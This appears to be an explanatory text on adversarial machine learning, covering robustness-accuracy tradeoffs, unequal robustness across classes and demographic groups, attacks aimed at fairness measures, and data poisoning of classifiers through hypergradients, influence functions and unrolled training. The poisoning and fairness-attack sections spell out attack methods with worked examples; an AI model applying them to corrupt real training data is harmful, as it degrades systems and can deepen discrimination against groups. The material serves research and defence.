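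| Data and budget | Networks | Average robust accuracy | Average clean accuracy | Points behind the best ordinary network | Points behind a matching ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

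CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have stronger designs. It is still approximate, because for about half the networks Bunzel could not find an accuracy for exactly the same design and used that of a related design. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 17.5 to 14.0 points.

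More robustness does not always mean lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity budget, the ten most robust networks have clean accuracy on average 5.9 percentage points below that of the best ordinary network, about half the average gap for all 98 networks. Larger networks and more training data probably improved both robustness and clean accuracy.

Whether robustness is worth the loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. The best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Even if it fails on every attacked input, it makes fewer errors overall than the MeanSparse network as long as attackers alter less than about 7% of the inputs. This calculation treats every error as equally serious, but an error that an attacker has chosen may do much more harm than an accidental one. The gains in robustness and losses in accuracy from adversarial training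 also differ between classes.

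## Why the same attack harms some classes and groups more

A classifier can be equally accurate on two subgroups and still be much easier to attack on one of them. Accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary each input lies, while an attack's success also depends on the input's distance from the boundary. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) gives a made-up example in which a boundary perfectly separates two classes, each containing round points and crosses. The attacker's perturbation budget is large enough to push 70% of the round points across the boundary but only 30% of the crosses, so accuracy falls from 100% to 30% on the round points and to 70% on the crosses. If the subgroups are equally large, the overall robust accuracy is 50%, an average that hides the difference between them.

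A different boundary also separates the same points perfectly but leaves 30% of each subgroup within reach of the attack. An auditor who only compares predictions with true classes can't tell the two classifiers apart, since they make the same decision on every point.

### Measuring how far each subgroup lies from the boundary

Nanda and colleagues use the term robustness bias for cases where the members of a subgroup lie significantly closer to the decision boundary than everyone else, or significantly farther from it. To measure it for a subgroup P, they draw a curve over all distances τ:

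I(τ) = (members of P that are correctly classified and farther than τ from the boundary) / (all members of P)

The curve shows the subgroup's robust accuracy against a perfect attack with a budget of τ. It starts at the subgroup's ordinary accuracy and falls as τ grows. The subgroup's overall score is the area under its curve minus the area under the curve for everyone else, divided by the area for everyone else. A score of −0.2 means that the subgroup's area is 20% smaller than everyone else's, so the subgroup is less robust overall.

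The area equals the subgroup's average distance to the boundary, with misclassified inputs counted as zero, so the score mixes robustness with accuracy. If the correctly classified members of two groups are all 0.5 from the boundary, but the classifier gets 90% of the first group right and 72% of the second, the areas are 0.45 and 0.36. The second group then scores −0.2, although its correctly classified members are as hard to attack as the first group's. The formal definition of robustness bias avoids this problem by leaving out misclassified inputs.

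### An audit of ordinary image networks

Nanda and colleagues looked for robustness bias in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with both its 100 classes and its 20 broader ones), and two collections of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace. For the face photographs, the networks predicted each person's age group. Both face collections also include gender labels, and UTKFace includes race labels. They tested five widely used networks (AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and SqueezeNet) and several smaller or more specialised ones.

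Nobody can compute the exact distance from an input to a deep network's decision boundary, so the researchers estimated upper and lower bounds. They used the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks for the upper bound and randomized smoothing for the lower bound, which holds only for the smoothed classifier.

They checked these estimates using logistic regression, for which the exact distance is easy to calculate. For 151 subgroups, they compared the estimated and exact signs of the score, which indicate whether a subgroup is more or less robust than the rest. Each of the two attacks gave the correct sign for 125 subgroups (83%), and smoothing for 101 (67%). Guessing would be right about half the time, so smoothing is a rather weak guide even to the direction of the bias.

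In the five deep networks, the two attacks agreed in 708 of 755 comparisons. Both attacks follow gradients and could fail on the same inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used different methods. Smoothing agreed with them in about three quarters of the comparisons on CIFAR-10 and UTKFace, but in only 54% on CIFAR-100.

On UTKFace, every network's predictions tended to be less robust for people labelled "black" and people aged 40 to 60. Predictions were more robust for people labelled "asian" and children up to 15. The results for people aged 15 to 25 and over 60 varied between networks. Nanda and colleagues conclude that robustness bias depends partly on the data and partly on the network. Much of the pattern appeared early, since more than 80% of the scores had the same sign after one pass through the training data as at the end of training.

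The comparison by race does not show what causes the differences, because it does not adjust for other factors such as age. A group with more people aged 40 to 60 could appear less robust for that reason alone. The researchers describe the racial categories as reductive and consider predicting age from a face a flawed task. They used the task to show that the bias can occur, and the results are weak evidence of how large it would be in a deployed system.

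### Adversarial training favours the easier class

Adversarial training moves the boundary to make attacks harder, but it does not help all classes equally. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain why using a model with two classes of equal size, one tightly clustered and the other spread out. Every feature averages −η in the compact class and +η in the spread-out class. Because all features are equally informative, the best linear classifier adds them up and compares the total with a threshold, so the problem reduces to one number per input.

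Suppose this number is normally distributed, with an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the compact class, and an average of +2 and a standard deviation of 2 in the other. The threshold that gives the fewest errors on unaltered inputs is −0.34, where the two bell curves cross.

If an attacker can now move each input by up to 1, the worst attack moves every input that far towards the other class, so the defender effectively faces classes centred on −1 and +1. A threshold of −0.34 now lies in a dense part of the compact class. Moving it slightly to the right corrects about twice as many errors in that class as it adds in the other, so the best threshold under attack is further right, at 0.24.

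| Threshold | Clean error, compact class | Clean error, spread-out class | Error under attack, compact class | Error under attack, spread-out class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.34 (fewest clean errors) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| 0.24 (fewest errors under attack) | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

The new threshold lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, but it opens a gap of 24 percentage points between two classes that were almost equally vulnerable. Xu and colleagues prove that in this model, training for robustness shifts clean errors from the compact class to the spread-out one whenever the budget is smaller than η.

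They found a similar pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, even though that dataset has the same number of images in each class.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
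| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

In one paper, adversarial training raised the error rate on unattacked images by 23.5 percentage points for cats but only 4.3 for cars, and it protected cars much better from attack. The results were similar with a larger network, with pictures of house numbers, under L2 attacks and with randomized smoothing. The paper gives slightly different figures for cats in different places.

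The ordinary network's classes were equally vulnerable only because the attack budget was large enough to make the network misclassify every image. This is compatible with the robustness bias that Nanda and colleagues found in ordinary networks, because they compared subgroups over the whole range of distances.

The two-class model does not explain everything in the table either. It predicts that accuracy on unaltered inputs will rise for the easier class, but the error on unaltered images of cars more than tripled, roughly the same proportional increase as for cats. Adversarial training also discards faint patterns that help to identify every class, and the two-class model contains no such patterns.

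Cats are the weakest class in many other networks too. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) compared classes in 22 defended networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and "automobile" was the strongest in 10 of the 17. Shah and colleagues think this consistency points to a property of the data rather than of the training method.

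They also found that more robust networks tend to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes. This result depends partly on their measure of the gap, which is the strongest class's score minus the weakest's. If those scores rise from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.3, the gap widens although their ratio is unchanged. Each class's score is the average lead of the correct class in the softmax output, multiplied by 1.25. They present this score as a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to the boundary. But multiplying all the logits by a large constant would raise the score of every correctly classified image to nearly 1.25 without moving the boundary, so the scores are more useful for comparing classes within a network than as distances.

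### When one class is rare

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* that robustness can also lower accuracy on unaltered inputs for a class that is no harder than the other but has fewer examples. One case they study separates the effect of rarity from the loss of faint patterns.

The example has 52 features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Four strong features average +1 in the rare class and −1 in the common class. The other 48 are weak and average +0.5 and −0.5. The common class is about 7.4 times as frequent. The best ordinary classifier predicts the rare class when the following logit is positive:

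2 × (sum of the strong features) + 1 × (sum of the weak features) − 2

The constant −2 is −ln 7.4 and reflects how common each class is. At the centre of the rare class the logit is 8 + 24 − 2 = 30, so the constant has little effect there. The error is below 0.1% in both classes.

With an L-infinity budget of 0.75, an attacker can reverse the weak features, so the best robust classifier ignores them. The attacker can also reduce the averages of the strong features from ±1 to ±0.25, so the robust classifier gives these features a quarter of their former weight. Its logit is

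0.5 × (sum of the strong features) − 2

The constant has not changed, because the classes are as unequal in size as before. At the centre of the rare class the logit is now 2 − 2 = 0, which is on the boundary. The classifier therefore gets half of the rare class wrong even without an attack, while its error on the common class stays below 0.1%. If both classes were equally frequent, the robust classifier would have an error of 2.3% on each. Most of the damage therefore comes from the classifier's greater reliance on class frequency rather than from the loss of the weak features.

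Hu and colleagues prove that robustness widens the accuracy gap between two classes whenever the classes are normally distributed with the same spread and differ in size. The proof doesn't extend to data with many extreme values. For one such distribution, the gap can stay the same or shrink.

The experimental results were also mixed. With a linear classifier on MNIST, adversarial training caused a larger extra gap between classes as one class became rarer. With a small network on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, the extra gap almost vanished once one class was five or ten times as common as the other, because the ordinary classifier already misclassified nearly all of the rare class and adversarial training could hardly do worse.

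### What it costs to help the weakest class

Xu and colleagues tried to narrow the gaps between classes by adjusting adversarial training while it runs. They regularly test the network on separate images and look for classes whose error rates exceed the average by more than a set margin, such as 5 percentage points. They count clean errors separately from boundary errors, which are inputs that the network classifies correctly until they are attacked. One method, reweighting, makes the errors of these classes count more in the loss. The other, remargin, trains these classes with a larger perturbation budget, up to 16/255.

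| Training on CIFAR-10 | Average clean error | Worst class, clean error | Average error under attack | Worst class, error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| With reweighting | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| With remargin | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| With both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Reweighting was the most efficient way to reduce clean errors in the worst class, but it did little to reduce boundary errors. When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to boundary errors for deer alone, those errors fell but clean errors for deer rose. Training with a larger perturbation budget for deer reduced boundary errors without raising clean errors. Combining the two methods raised the average clean error by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it on the house-number data. The worst CIFAR-10 class still failed on about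 70% of attacked images, and the tests used PGD rather than a stronger combination of attacks such as AutoAttack.

Other remedies change the labels. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses soft labels, which give most of the probability to the correct class and spread the rest over the others. A label that gives the correct class 95% pushes the network harder toward that class than one that gives it 65%. Zhao, Chen and colleagues therefore gave hard classes the sharper label and easy classes the softer one, and compared this with using 80% for every class.

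For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average rose only from 52.12% to 52.36%. Since the classes are equally large, the other eight must have lost an average of about 1.5 percentage points each. That loss seems modest, but whether it is acceptable depends on which classes matter. Zhao and colleagues then developed a method that adjusts the labels automatically during training, and found that it worked even better when combined with reweighting and remargin.

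Attacks can also lead to some wrong classes more often than others, as when altered images from several classes tend to be misclassified as the same class. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes a training method that aims to balance both how easily an attacker can push inputs out of each class and how often those inputs are assigned to each wrong class.

### Fewer measurements on groups of people

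Evidence about classes is much stronger than evidence about demographic groups. Researchers have measured gaps between classes repeatedly and with several training methods, most recently in 2026. Nanda and colleagues' 2020 audit of demographic groups covers two collections of face photographs. Even in that audit, about 130 of the 151 subgroups were CIFAR classes, and most of the others were age groups that the networks had to predict.

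The explanations for class gaps don't automatically apply to demographic groups. In the theories of Xu and Hu, each subgroup is a class, so moving the boundary away from one subgroup moves it towards the other. A demographic group usually contains members of both classes, such as loan applicants who would repay and those who would default, so moving the boundary can help some members and harm others. A group can also be small without either class being rare.

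### Attacks aimed at a fairness measure

An attacker may want to widen the gap between groups rather than cause as many errors as possible. Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, adapt PGD to this goal by replacing the usual loss with the gap between the groups' average outputs:

| average output in group 1 − average output in group 0 |

If group 1 has the higher average output, an attacker can widen the gap between the groups by following the input gradient to raise the output for everyone in group 1 and lower it for everyone in group 0. An attack on accuracy instead lowers the output for people who deserve a positive decision, such as loan applicants who would repay, and raises it for those who don't.

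| Applicant | Attack on accuracy | Attack on fairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1, would repay | Lowers the output | Raises the output |
| Group 1, would default | Raises the output | Raises the output |
| Group 0, would repay | Lowers the output | Lowers the output |
| Group 0, would default | Raises the output | Lowers the output |

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay, and the lender judges all of them correctly. If the attack on accuracy succeeds completely, every decision in both groups is wrong, but the lender still approves 50 people in each, so the statistical parity and equalized odds differences are both zero. If the attack on fairness succeeds completely, half of the decisions are still correct, but the lender approves everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0, so both differences are 100 percentage points. Because there was no gap before the attack,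 the attacker can choose which group to favour. A test that measures only robust accuracy would therefore rank the less discriminatory result as the worse one.

In an experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Chai and Wang compared true positive rates for younger and older people. The gap was 0.03 without an attack and 0.86 under an attack with a budget of 0.1, so a small gap on unaltered inputs does not guarantee a small gap under attack. The result does not show that older people's photographs were closer to the decision boundary, because an attacker who can change almost any decision can produce a gap close to 1 between any two groups. The attacker must also be able to alter many people's inputs and know each person's group, which is more plausible for someone who controls the system's data feed than for a single applicant.

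Chai and Wang's defence combines adversarial training against accuracy attacks with a constraint on the fairness gap. They report better robustness to both kinds of attack on four datasets. As the table shows, both attacks push the output in the same direction for group 1's defaulters and group 0's repayers, which may be why ordinary adversarial training helps. For the other applicants, their proofs rely on similar people in the opposite group. A repayer in group 1, for example, benefits from protection given to a similar repayer in group 0, so the guarantee weakens as the groups differ more.

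### How equal error rates can make attacks easier

A fairness constraint can also make a classifier easier to attack. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studies training that penalises differences in average loss between groups to equalise their error rates. Like Xu's, its theory uses compact and spread-out classes, and it treats each class as a group.

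In the earlier example, a threshold of −0.67 gives both classes a clean error of 9.1%. This threshold is closer to the compact class than the ordinary one, whereas adversarial training moves the threshold away from that class. The errors become unequal when the attacker moves each input by 1, rising to 36.9% in the compact class and 20.2% in the other. Their average is 28.6%, compared with 25.3% for the ordinary threshold under the same attack.

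Tran and colleagues prove that the three thresholds fall in this order for a range of spreads and budgets. They also prove that the equal-error threshold has the smallest average distance to the data of any threshold between the two class averages. The average distance from a threshold to a set of points is smallest at their median. If two classes are equally large and have equal error rates, half of all the points lie on each side of the threshold, so it is the median. This argument depends on the groups being the classes, so if a lender's groups each contain both repayers and defaulters, equal error rates don't require the threshold to be at the median.

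Tran and colleagues tested the theory on deep networks using UTKFace, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. On UTKFace, ethnicity or age group was both the class and the protected group, while in the other two datasets the ordinary classes were the groups. As they increased the fairness penalty, the gap in error rates shrank, overall clean errors rose and the estimated distance to the boundary fell sharply. They estimated this distance by the top class's lead in the softmax output, which can fall because a network has become less confident, even if the boundary hasn't moved. The attacks provide more direct evidence, since boundary errors on the UTKFace ethnicity task were up to 9% higher with the penalty than without it.

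In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, a review of such conflicts, Cresswell (2025) warns that giving an underrepresented group more influence in training can make that group easier to attack. In the threshold example, the other group becomes more vulnerable instead. A developer who adds a fairness constraint should therefore measure robust accuracy for every group, not only the one the constraint is meant to help.

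Tran and colleagues also tried combining the fairness penalty with adversarial training. Larger training budgets moved the data farther from the boundary but increased clean errors, and a stronger fairness penalty reduced the distance again. They had more success replacing cross-entropy with the ramp loss, which caps each example's loss at 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few badly misclassified examples can dominate a group's average loss and pull the boundary far towards the other group. Fair classifiers trained with the ramp loss made fewer errors under attack than those trained with unbounded losses.

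## Poisoning by differentiating through training

Attackers who can contribute training data can change a classifier's weights so that it gets certain inputs wrong, without altering those inputs. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), the most exposed classifiers are those that keep learning while in use and those retrained on data collected in use. A spam filter that learns from its users' reports is an example. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) warns that a malicious user can gradually degrade such a system by giving it wrong feedback.

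To choose the most damaging training data, the attacker has to predict how that data will change the trained weights. This requires the hypergradient, which is the derivative of the trained model's loss with respect to its training data. The input gradient doesn't help because it is computed with the weights held fixed.

### One optimisation problem inside another

Write P for the poison points, θ for the weights, V for the average loss on clean data and T for the loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned training data. The attacker's problem is

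maximise V(θ*(P)) over P, where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises T(θ, P)

The attacker usually fixes the labels of the poison points in advance and optimises only their features. Like adversarial training, this is a nested optimisation problem, but here the attacker acts first and the learner then trains on the poisoned data. In adversarial training, the defender chooses the weights in anticipation of the attack.

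Testing a single choice of P means training a whole classifier, so the attacker can't try many at random. Calculus gives a direction to search in. When training finishes at a minimum of T, the parameter gradient of T is zero. If the attacker moves a poison point by a tiny amount dp, the weights have to shift by whatever amount dθ makes the gradient zero again:

H · dθ + M · dp = 0

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of T with respect to each pair of weights. M holds the mixed second derivatives, taken once with respect to a weight and once with respect to a feature of the poison point. Solving for dθ and applying the chain rule gives the hypergradient:

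dV/dp = −v · H⁻¹ · M

- M measures how moving the poison point changes its pull on each weight.
- H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, converts that pull into the distance the weights move before the other training data stop them.
- v is the parameter gradient of the clean loss, so it measures how much damage the movement does.

This technique is implicit differentiation, which works without an explicit formula for θ*.

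### A threshold between two means

A classifier might use one feature and put its threshold midway between the means of two classes. Class A has nine training points with a mean of 0, and class B has a mean of 2. The threshold is therefore 1, and the classifier assigns anything below it to A. An attacker adds one point at 5 with the label A. The mean of A's ten points rises to 0.5, and the threshold moves to 1.25.

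Finding a mean is itself a small training problem, because the mean is the value a that minimises half the sum of the squared distances to the points. Each point adds 1 to the second derivative with respect to a, so H = 10. The poison point at p contributes ½(p − a)² to the loss, which has a mixed derivative of M = −1. The mean of A therefore moves by

−(1/10) × (−1) = 1/10

for each unit that the poison point moves. This matches the direct calculation, since the mean is p/10. The threshold moves by 1/20.

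The last factor, v, depends on the damage the attacker wants. Suppose future inputs are normally distributed around 0 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker wants to raise the average error rate of the two classes. The poison point at 5 raised this rate from 15.9% to 16.6%. Near this threshold, the average error rises by about 3 percentage points per unit of a, so the hypergradient is about 0.3 points per unit of p. The exact increase from moving the poison point from 5 to 6 is 0.32 points.

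With the poison point at 0, the hypergradient would be zero, because the threshold would still be 1, where the average error is lowest and a tiny shift in either direction does no harm. Attacks on overall accuracy often have this problem, because a well-trained classifier is already close to the minimum of its clean loss, where v is small. Attackers therefore tend to start from a point that already does some damage, such as a class B point with the label A. They also need limits on the features. A poison point at 20 would move the threshold to 2 and make the classifier mislabel half of class B, and a more distant point would do even more harm.

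In this example, inverting H only means dividing by 10. The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, which would take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. The attacker can avoid storing it by solving H · u = v for u and multiplying u by −M, which gives the hypergradient for every feature of every poison point at once. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) explain in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* that multiplying H by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, so iterative methods can use such products to find the solution. The attacker still has to solve the equation again each time the poison points move.

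### Using the optimality conditions of a support vector machine

Biggio and colleagues avoided the large Hessian in 2012 because a support vector machine depends on only some of its training points. Training finds a boundary with a wide margin, a strip on either side that ideally contains no training points. Points well outside the strip don't affect the boundary. Points on the strip's edge have adjustable weights, while those inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary have the largest weight allowed.

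When the poison point moves slightly, the points on the edge have to stay there, and the total weights of the two classes have to stay equal. This gives one linear equation for each edge point, plus one for the balance between the classes. The attacker solves these equations to find how the boundary will shift. The size of the matrix to invert depends on the number of edge points, not the number of pixels in each image.

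The attack on handwritten digits went as follows:

1. Copy an image of one digit, such as a 7, and give it the label of another, such as 1.
2. Train the support vector machine on 100 ordinary images and this one.
3. Calculate how the loss on 500 separate images would change with each pixel of the poison image.
4. Move the poison image a small, fixed distance in the direction that raises this loss fastest, and retrain.
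5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss stops rising noticeably.

The steps must be small because the equations hold only while every training point stays in its group. If the poison image ends up on the correct side for its label and well outside the strip, it no longer affects the boundary and the attack stalls.

The single poison image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% mainly because of the optimisation, since the randomly chosen mislabelled image it started from did much less damage. The gradient steps also made each image look more like its false label. The lower part of the 7 straightened like a 1, a 9 labelled 8 became rounder at the bottom, and a ring of noise around a 4 made it look more like a 0. A person checking the labels might therefore find the finished poison less suspicious than the original mislabelled image. When Biggio and colleagues added more poison images, the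 average error rose steadily, although results varied considerably between runs because the datasets were small.

The attack assumes that the attacker knows the learner's training data, but Biggio and colleagues note that the attacker could use a substitute dataset drawn from the same source.

### Estimating the effect of an example without retraining

Influence functions, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to modern classifiers in 2017, estimate the effect of a training example using only the model that is already trained. Adding an example shifts the weights by approximately

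−H⁻¹ · (parameter gradient of the loss on the new example)

with both factors taken from the existing model. Multiplying this by v gives the estimated change in the clean loss. The attacker can then differentiate the estimate with respect to the example's features to find out how to make it more harmful. To aim at one subgroup, the attacker computes v from that subgroup's loss alone.

In the threshold example, the nine clean points of class A give H = 9, and a new point at 5 has a gradient of −5. Influence functions predict that A's mean will rise by 5/9, or 0.56, but it actually rises by 0.5. The prediction is too high because the new point also increases the Hessian from 9 to 10. With nine poison points at 5, the predicted rise is 5 and the true rise is only 2.5. The method is most accurate when the attacker adds or changes a few examples, but a large drop in overall accuracy usually requires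 many.

### Differentiating through the training steps

The previous two methods assume that training ends at an exact minimum. Unrolling avoids this assumption by treating training as one long calculation, from the initial weights through every gradient step to the loss on clean data. Backpropagating through this calculation gives the effect of each poison point on that loss.

Suppose the learner in the threshold example finds A's mean by gradient descent, starting from a = 0 with a step size of 0.05. The gradient is 10a − p, so each step gives

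new a = 0.5 × (old a) + 0.05 × p

| Steps | Value of a when p = 5 | Derivative of a with respect to p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.0875 |
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.094 |
| Many | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Here a few steps are enough to get close to the exact derivative of 1/10. A network can require thousands of steps, and an attacker who unrolls only a few will underestimate effects that build up slowly. Unrolling also uses a lot of memory, because backpropagation needs the weights from every step. Storing a million weights for each of 10,000 steps takes 40 gigabytes.

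The 2017 paper's back-gradient method saves most of this memory by retracing training from the final weights. At each stage it adds back the step the learner subtracted. The exact step depended on the earlier weights, which the attacker no longer has, so the method estimates it from the gradient at the later weights. In the example, going back one step from 0.4375 gives 0.406 instead of the correct 0.375. The error shrinks quickly as the steps get smaller, and with steps a tenth as large, the method would give 0.3753 instead of 0.375. Because the method needs only a record of how the learner trains, it applies to neural networks as well as to convex models, whose training loss has no separate local minima.

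### Heavy losses in logistic regression

Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is especially easy to attack with these methods. The learner minimises the total loss plus λ times the squared L2 norm of the weights. The penalty adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction, so the penalised loss has exactly one minimum and its Hessian is always invertible.

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, used this to combine the two problems. Because only one set of weights makes the learner's gradient zero, they required a zero gradient and had a solver choose the weights and the poison points together. They tested the attack on eight datasets, adding poison points equal to 5–20% of the clean training data. The points' labels alternated between the two classes, and the attacker chose only the features. The table gives the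 average fall in test accuracy, in percentage points, over five random splits.

| Task | 5% poison | 20% poison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting spam | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Classifying universities | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Detecting forged banknotes | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| Predicting which orange juice a customer buys | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Classifying radar signals | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Identifying glass fragments | 1.5 | 17.1 |
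| Diagnosing breast cancer | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Predicting whether a stock index rises | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The 5% budget for the spam filter was 69 poisoned emails, added to 1,380 genuine training examples. With 10% or more poison, the filter's predictions had almost no correlation with the correct labels. The stock classifier lost little accuracy because its accuracy was only 51.2% before the attack. Finding the poison points took less than a second on average for every dataset except the spam data, which took between 8 and 68 seconds.

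Costa and colleagues suggest several reasons why the attack did more damage on some datasets than on others, such as how confidently the clean classifier separates the classes, but they do not test them. Their attacker also has more freedom than a real one would, because the poison points can combine feature values that never occur together in real data and the learner does not filter out suspicious examples.

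A local search shows that a certain amount of damage is possible, but a better search might find more. Costa and colleagues therefore also looked for an upper limit. The main obstacle is that the learner's gradient contains the probability that the classifier gives to each example's wrong label, and this probability is an awkward function of the weights. They replaced it with a free variable α between 0 and 1 and used the inequality

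ln(1 + exp(z)) + α ln α + (1 − α) ln(1 − α) − αz ≥ 0

where z is the example's logit, with its sign reversed if the label is positive. The left side is zero only when α equals the true probability. For z = 1, for instance, it is zero at α = 0.731 and 0.12 at α = 0.5. One extra constraint, which uses the sum of these expressions over all examples, therefore forces every α to its correct value. After another change of variables, the only difficult terms left are products of two unknowns, which solvers can bound fairly well.

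The resulting upper bounds on the loss were between 4.2% and 78.3% above the loss from the best attack found, compared with as much as 227% for the direct version of the problem. For the spam filter with 5% poison, the best attack found raised the total loss on clean training data to 913, and the upper bound was 967, apart from small numerical approximations. That attack was therefore close to the worst possible, but the solver did not prove any attack optimal within its one-hour limit.

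Hypergradients also work for some convex learners whose loss has corners. Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, attacked elastic-net regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Its penalty on the absolute value of each weight has a corner at zero, where the second derivative doesn't exist, so they smoothed the corner slightly and reduced the smoothing as the search went on. The attacker could change only the outcomes recorded for 100 training examples, by about 17% in the L2 norm. In five synthetic datasets, the average error on the data used to guide the attack rose from 8.5 to between 16 and 17. The best of 2,000 random changes raised it only to 11.3.

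### Smaller losses in neural networks

Neural networks usually lose less overall accuracy than convex models for the same amount of poison. Liao and colleagues compared several attacks that poisoned 3% of the data. One was TGDA, a 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues that uses hypergradients to train the poison points alongside a simulated learner. They then replaced TGDA's method for handling the inverse Hessian. The replacement was KFAC, an approximation that treats each layer of the network separately.

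KFAC approximates a layer's curvature using two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. The two matrices together have 2 million entries.

| Model | Accuracy without poison | Drop with flipped labels | Drop with TGDA | Drop with TGDA and KFAC |
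| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.3% | 1.52 points | 2.78 points | 5.40 points |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.0% | 0.05 points | 1.48 points | 3.99 points |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.3% | 0.17 points | 2.04 points | 3.44 points |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same data. KFAC more than doubled the damage to the fully connected network, so the earlier attack had made the network seem more resistant than it was. Testing a defence against evasion with a weak attack creates the same problem.

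Better gradients probably won't remove the whole difference, though. Flipping labels uses no gradients, and it did about 30 times more damage to logistic regression than to the network. This is probably because logistic regression has few weights, so fitting a mislabelled digit also changes its decisions on many other digits, while a network can fit that digit with less effect on the rest.

Non-convex training also makes the attacker's calculation less reliable. Two training runs on the same data can reach different minima if they start from different random weights. A hypergradient describes how one of these minima moves, but the victim's network may end up at another.

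The formula also requires an invertible Hessian and training that has reached an exact minimum. According to Liao and colleagues, network training rarely gets that far because it would take too much computation, so attackers compute the hypergradient at whatever weights they have. A network's loss is nearly flat in many directions, which makes both hypergradients and influence functions fragile. If the curvature in one direction is 0.01 and the attacker estimates it as 0.02, the predicted movement of the weights is half what it should be. If training has stopped at a point where the curvature is −0.01, the formula predicts movement in the wrong direction. Attackers often add a small constant to the curvature to keep the inverse stable, but this makes them underestimate movement in the flat directions.

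Cheap approximations to the inverse have trouble with the same directions. A common one uses the series

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

where h is the curvature in one direction. For h = 0.1, the true value is 10 and the first 50 terms add up to 9.9. For h = 0.01, the true value is 100 but 50 terms give only 39. Each term corresponds to one more training step with a step size of 1, so cutting the series short has the same effect as unrolling too few steps. Some methods keep only the first term, which ignores curvature altogether.

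Liao and colleagues measured these errors on linear regression with 100 training examples. Using 50 terms of the series gave a relative error of 0.01% with 10 weights but 14% with 500. KFAC's error was 0.8% in both cases. This test favours KFAC because in theory it matches the Hessian exactly for this kind of regression, so the poisoning experiments are better evidence that KFAC helps with real networks.

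Computing time is another obstacle. TGDA took 0.7 hours for logistic regression on MNIST and 21.5 hours for the convolutional network; KFAC reduced these times to 0.4 and 6.2 hours. Even the convolutional network was small by current standards, and it was far less accurate than the best ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. These experiments therefore give little evidence of how much general poisoning would harm a large modern classifier.

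Deep networks lose much of their accuracy when the attacker can alter the whole training set. Unlearnable examples are training images with changes too faint for people to notice, designed so that a network trained on them does badly on ordinary images. In Liao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, unlearnable examples made with KFAC hypergradients reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.4% to 42.3% and took 3.8 hours to make. A simpler method called error minimization reduced it to 32.7% in less than half an hour. It gives each image the perturbation that makes its label easiest to predict, so the network learns the perturbations instead of the objects in the pictures. This method doesn't require differentiating through a full training run.

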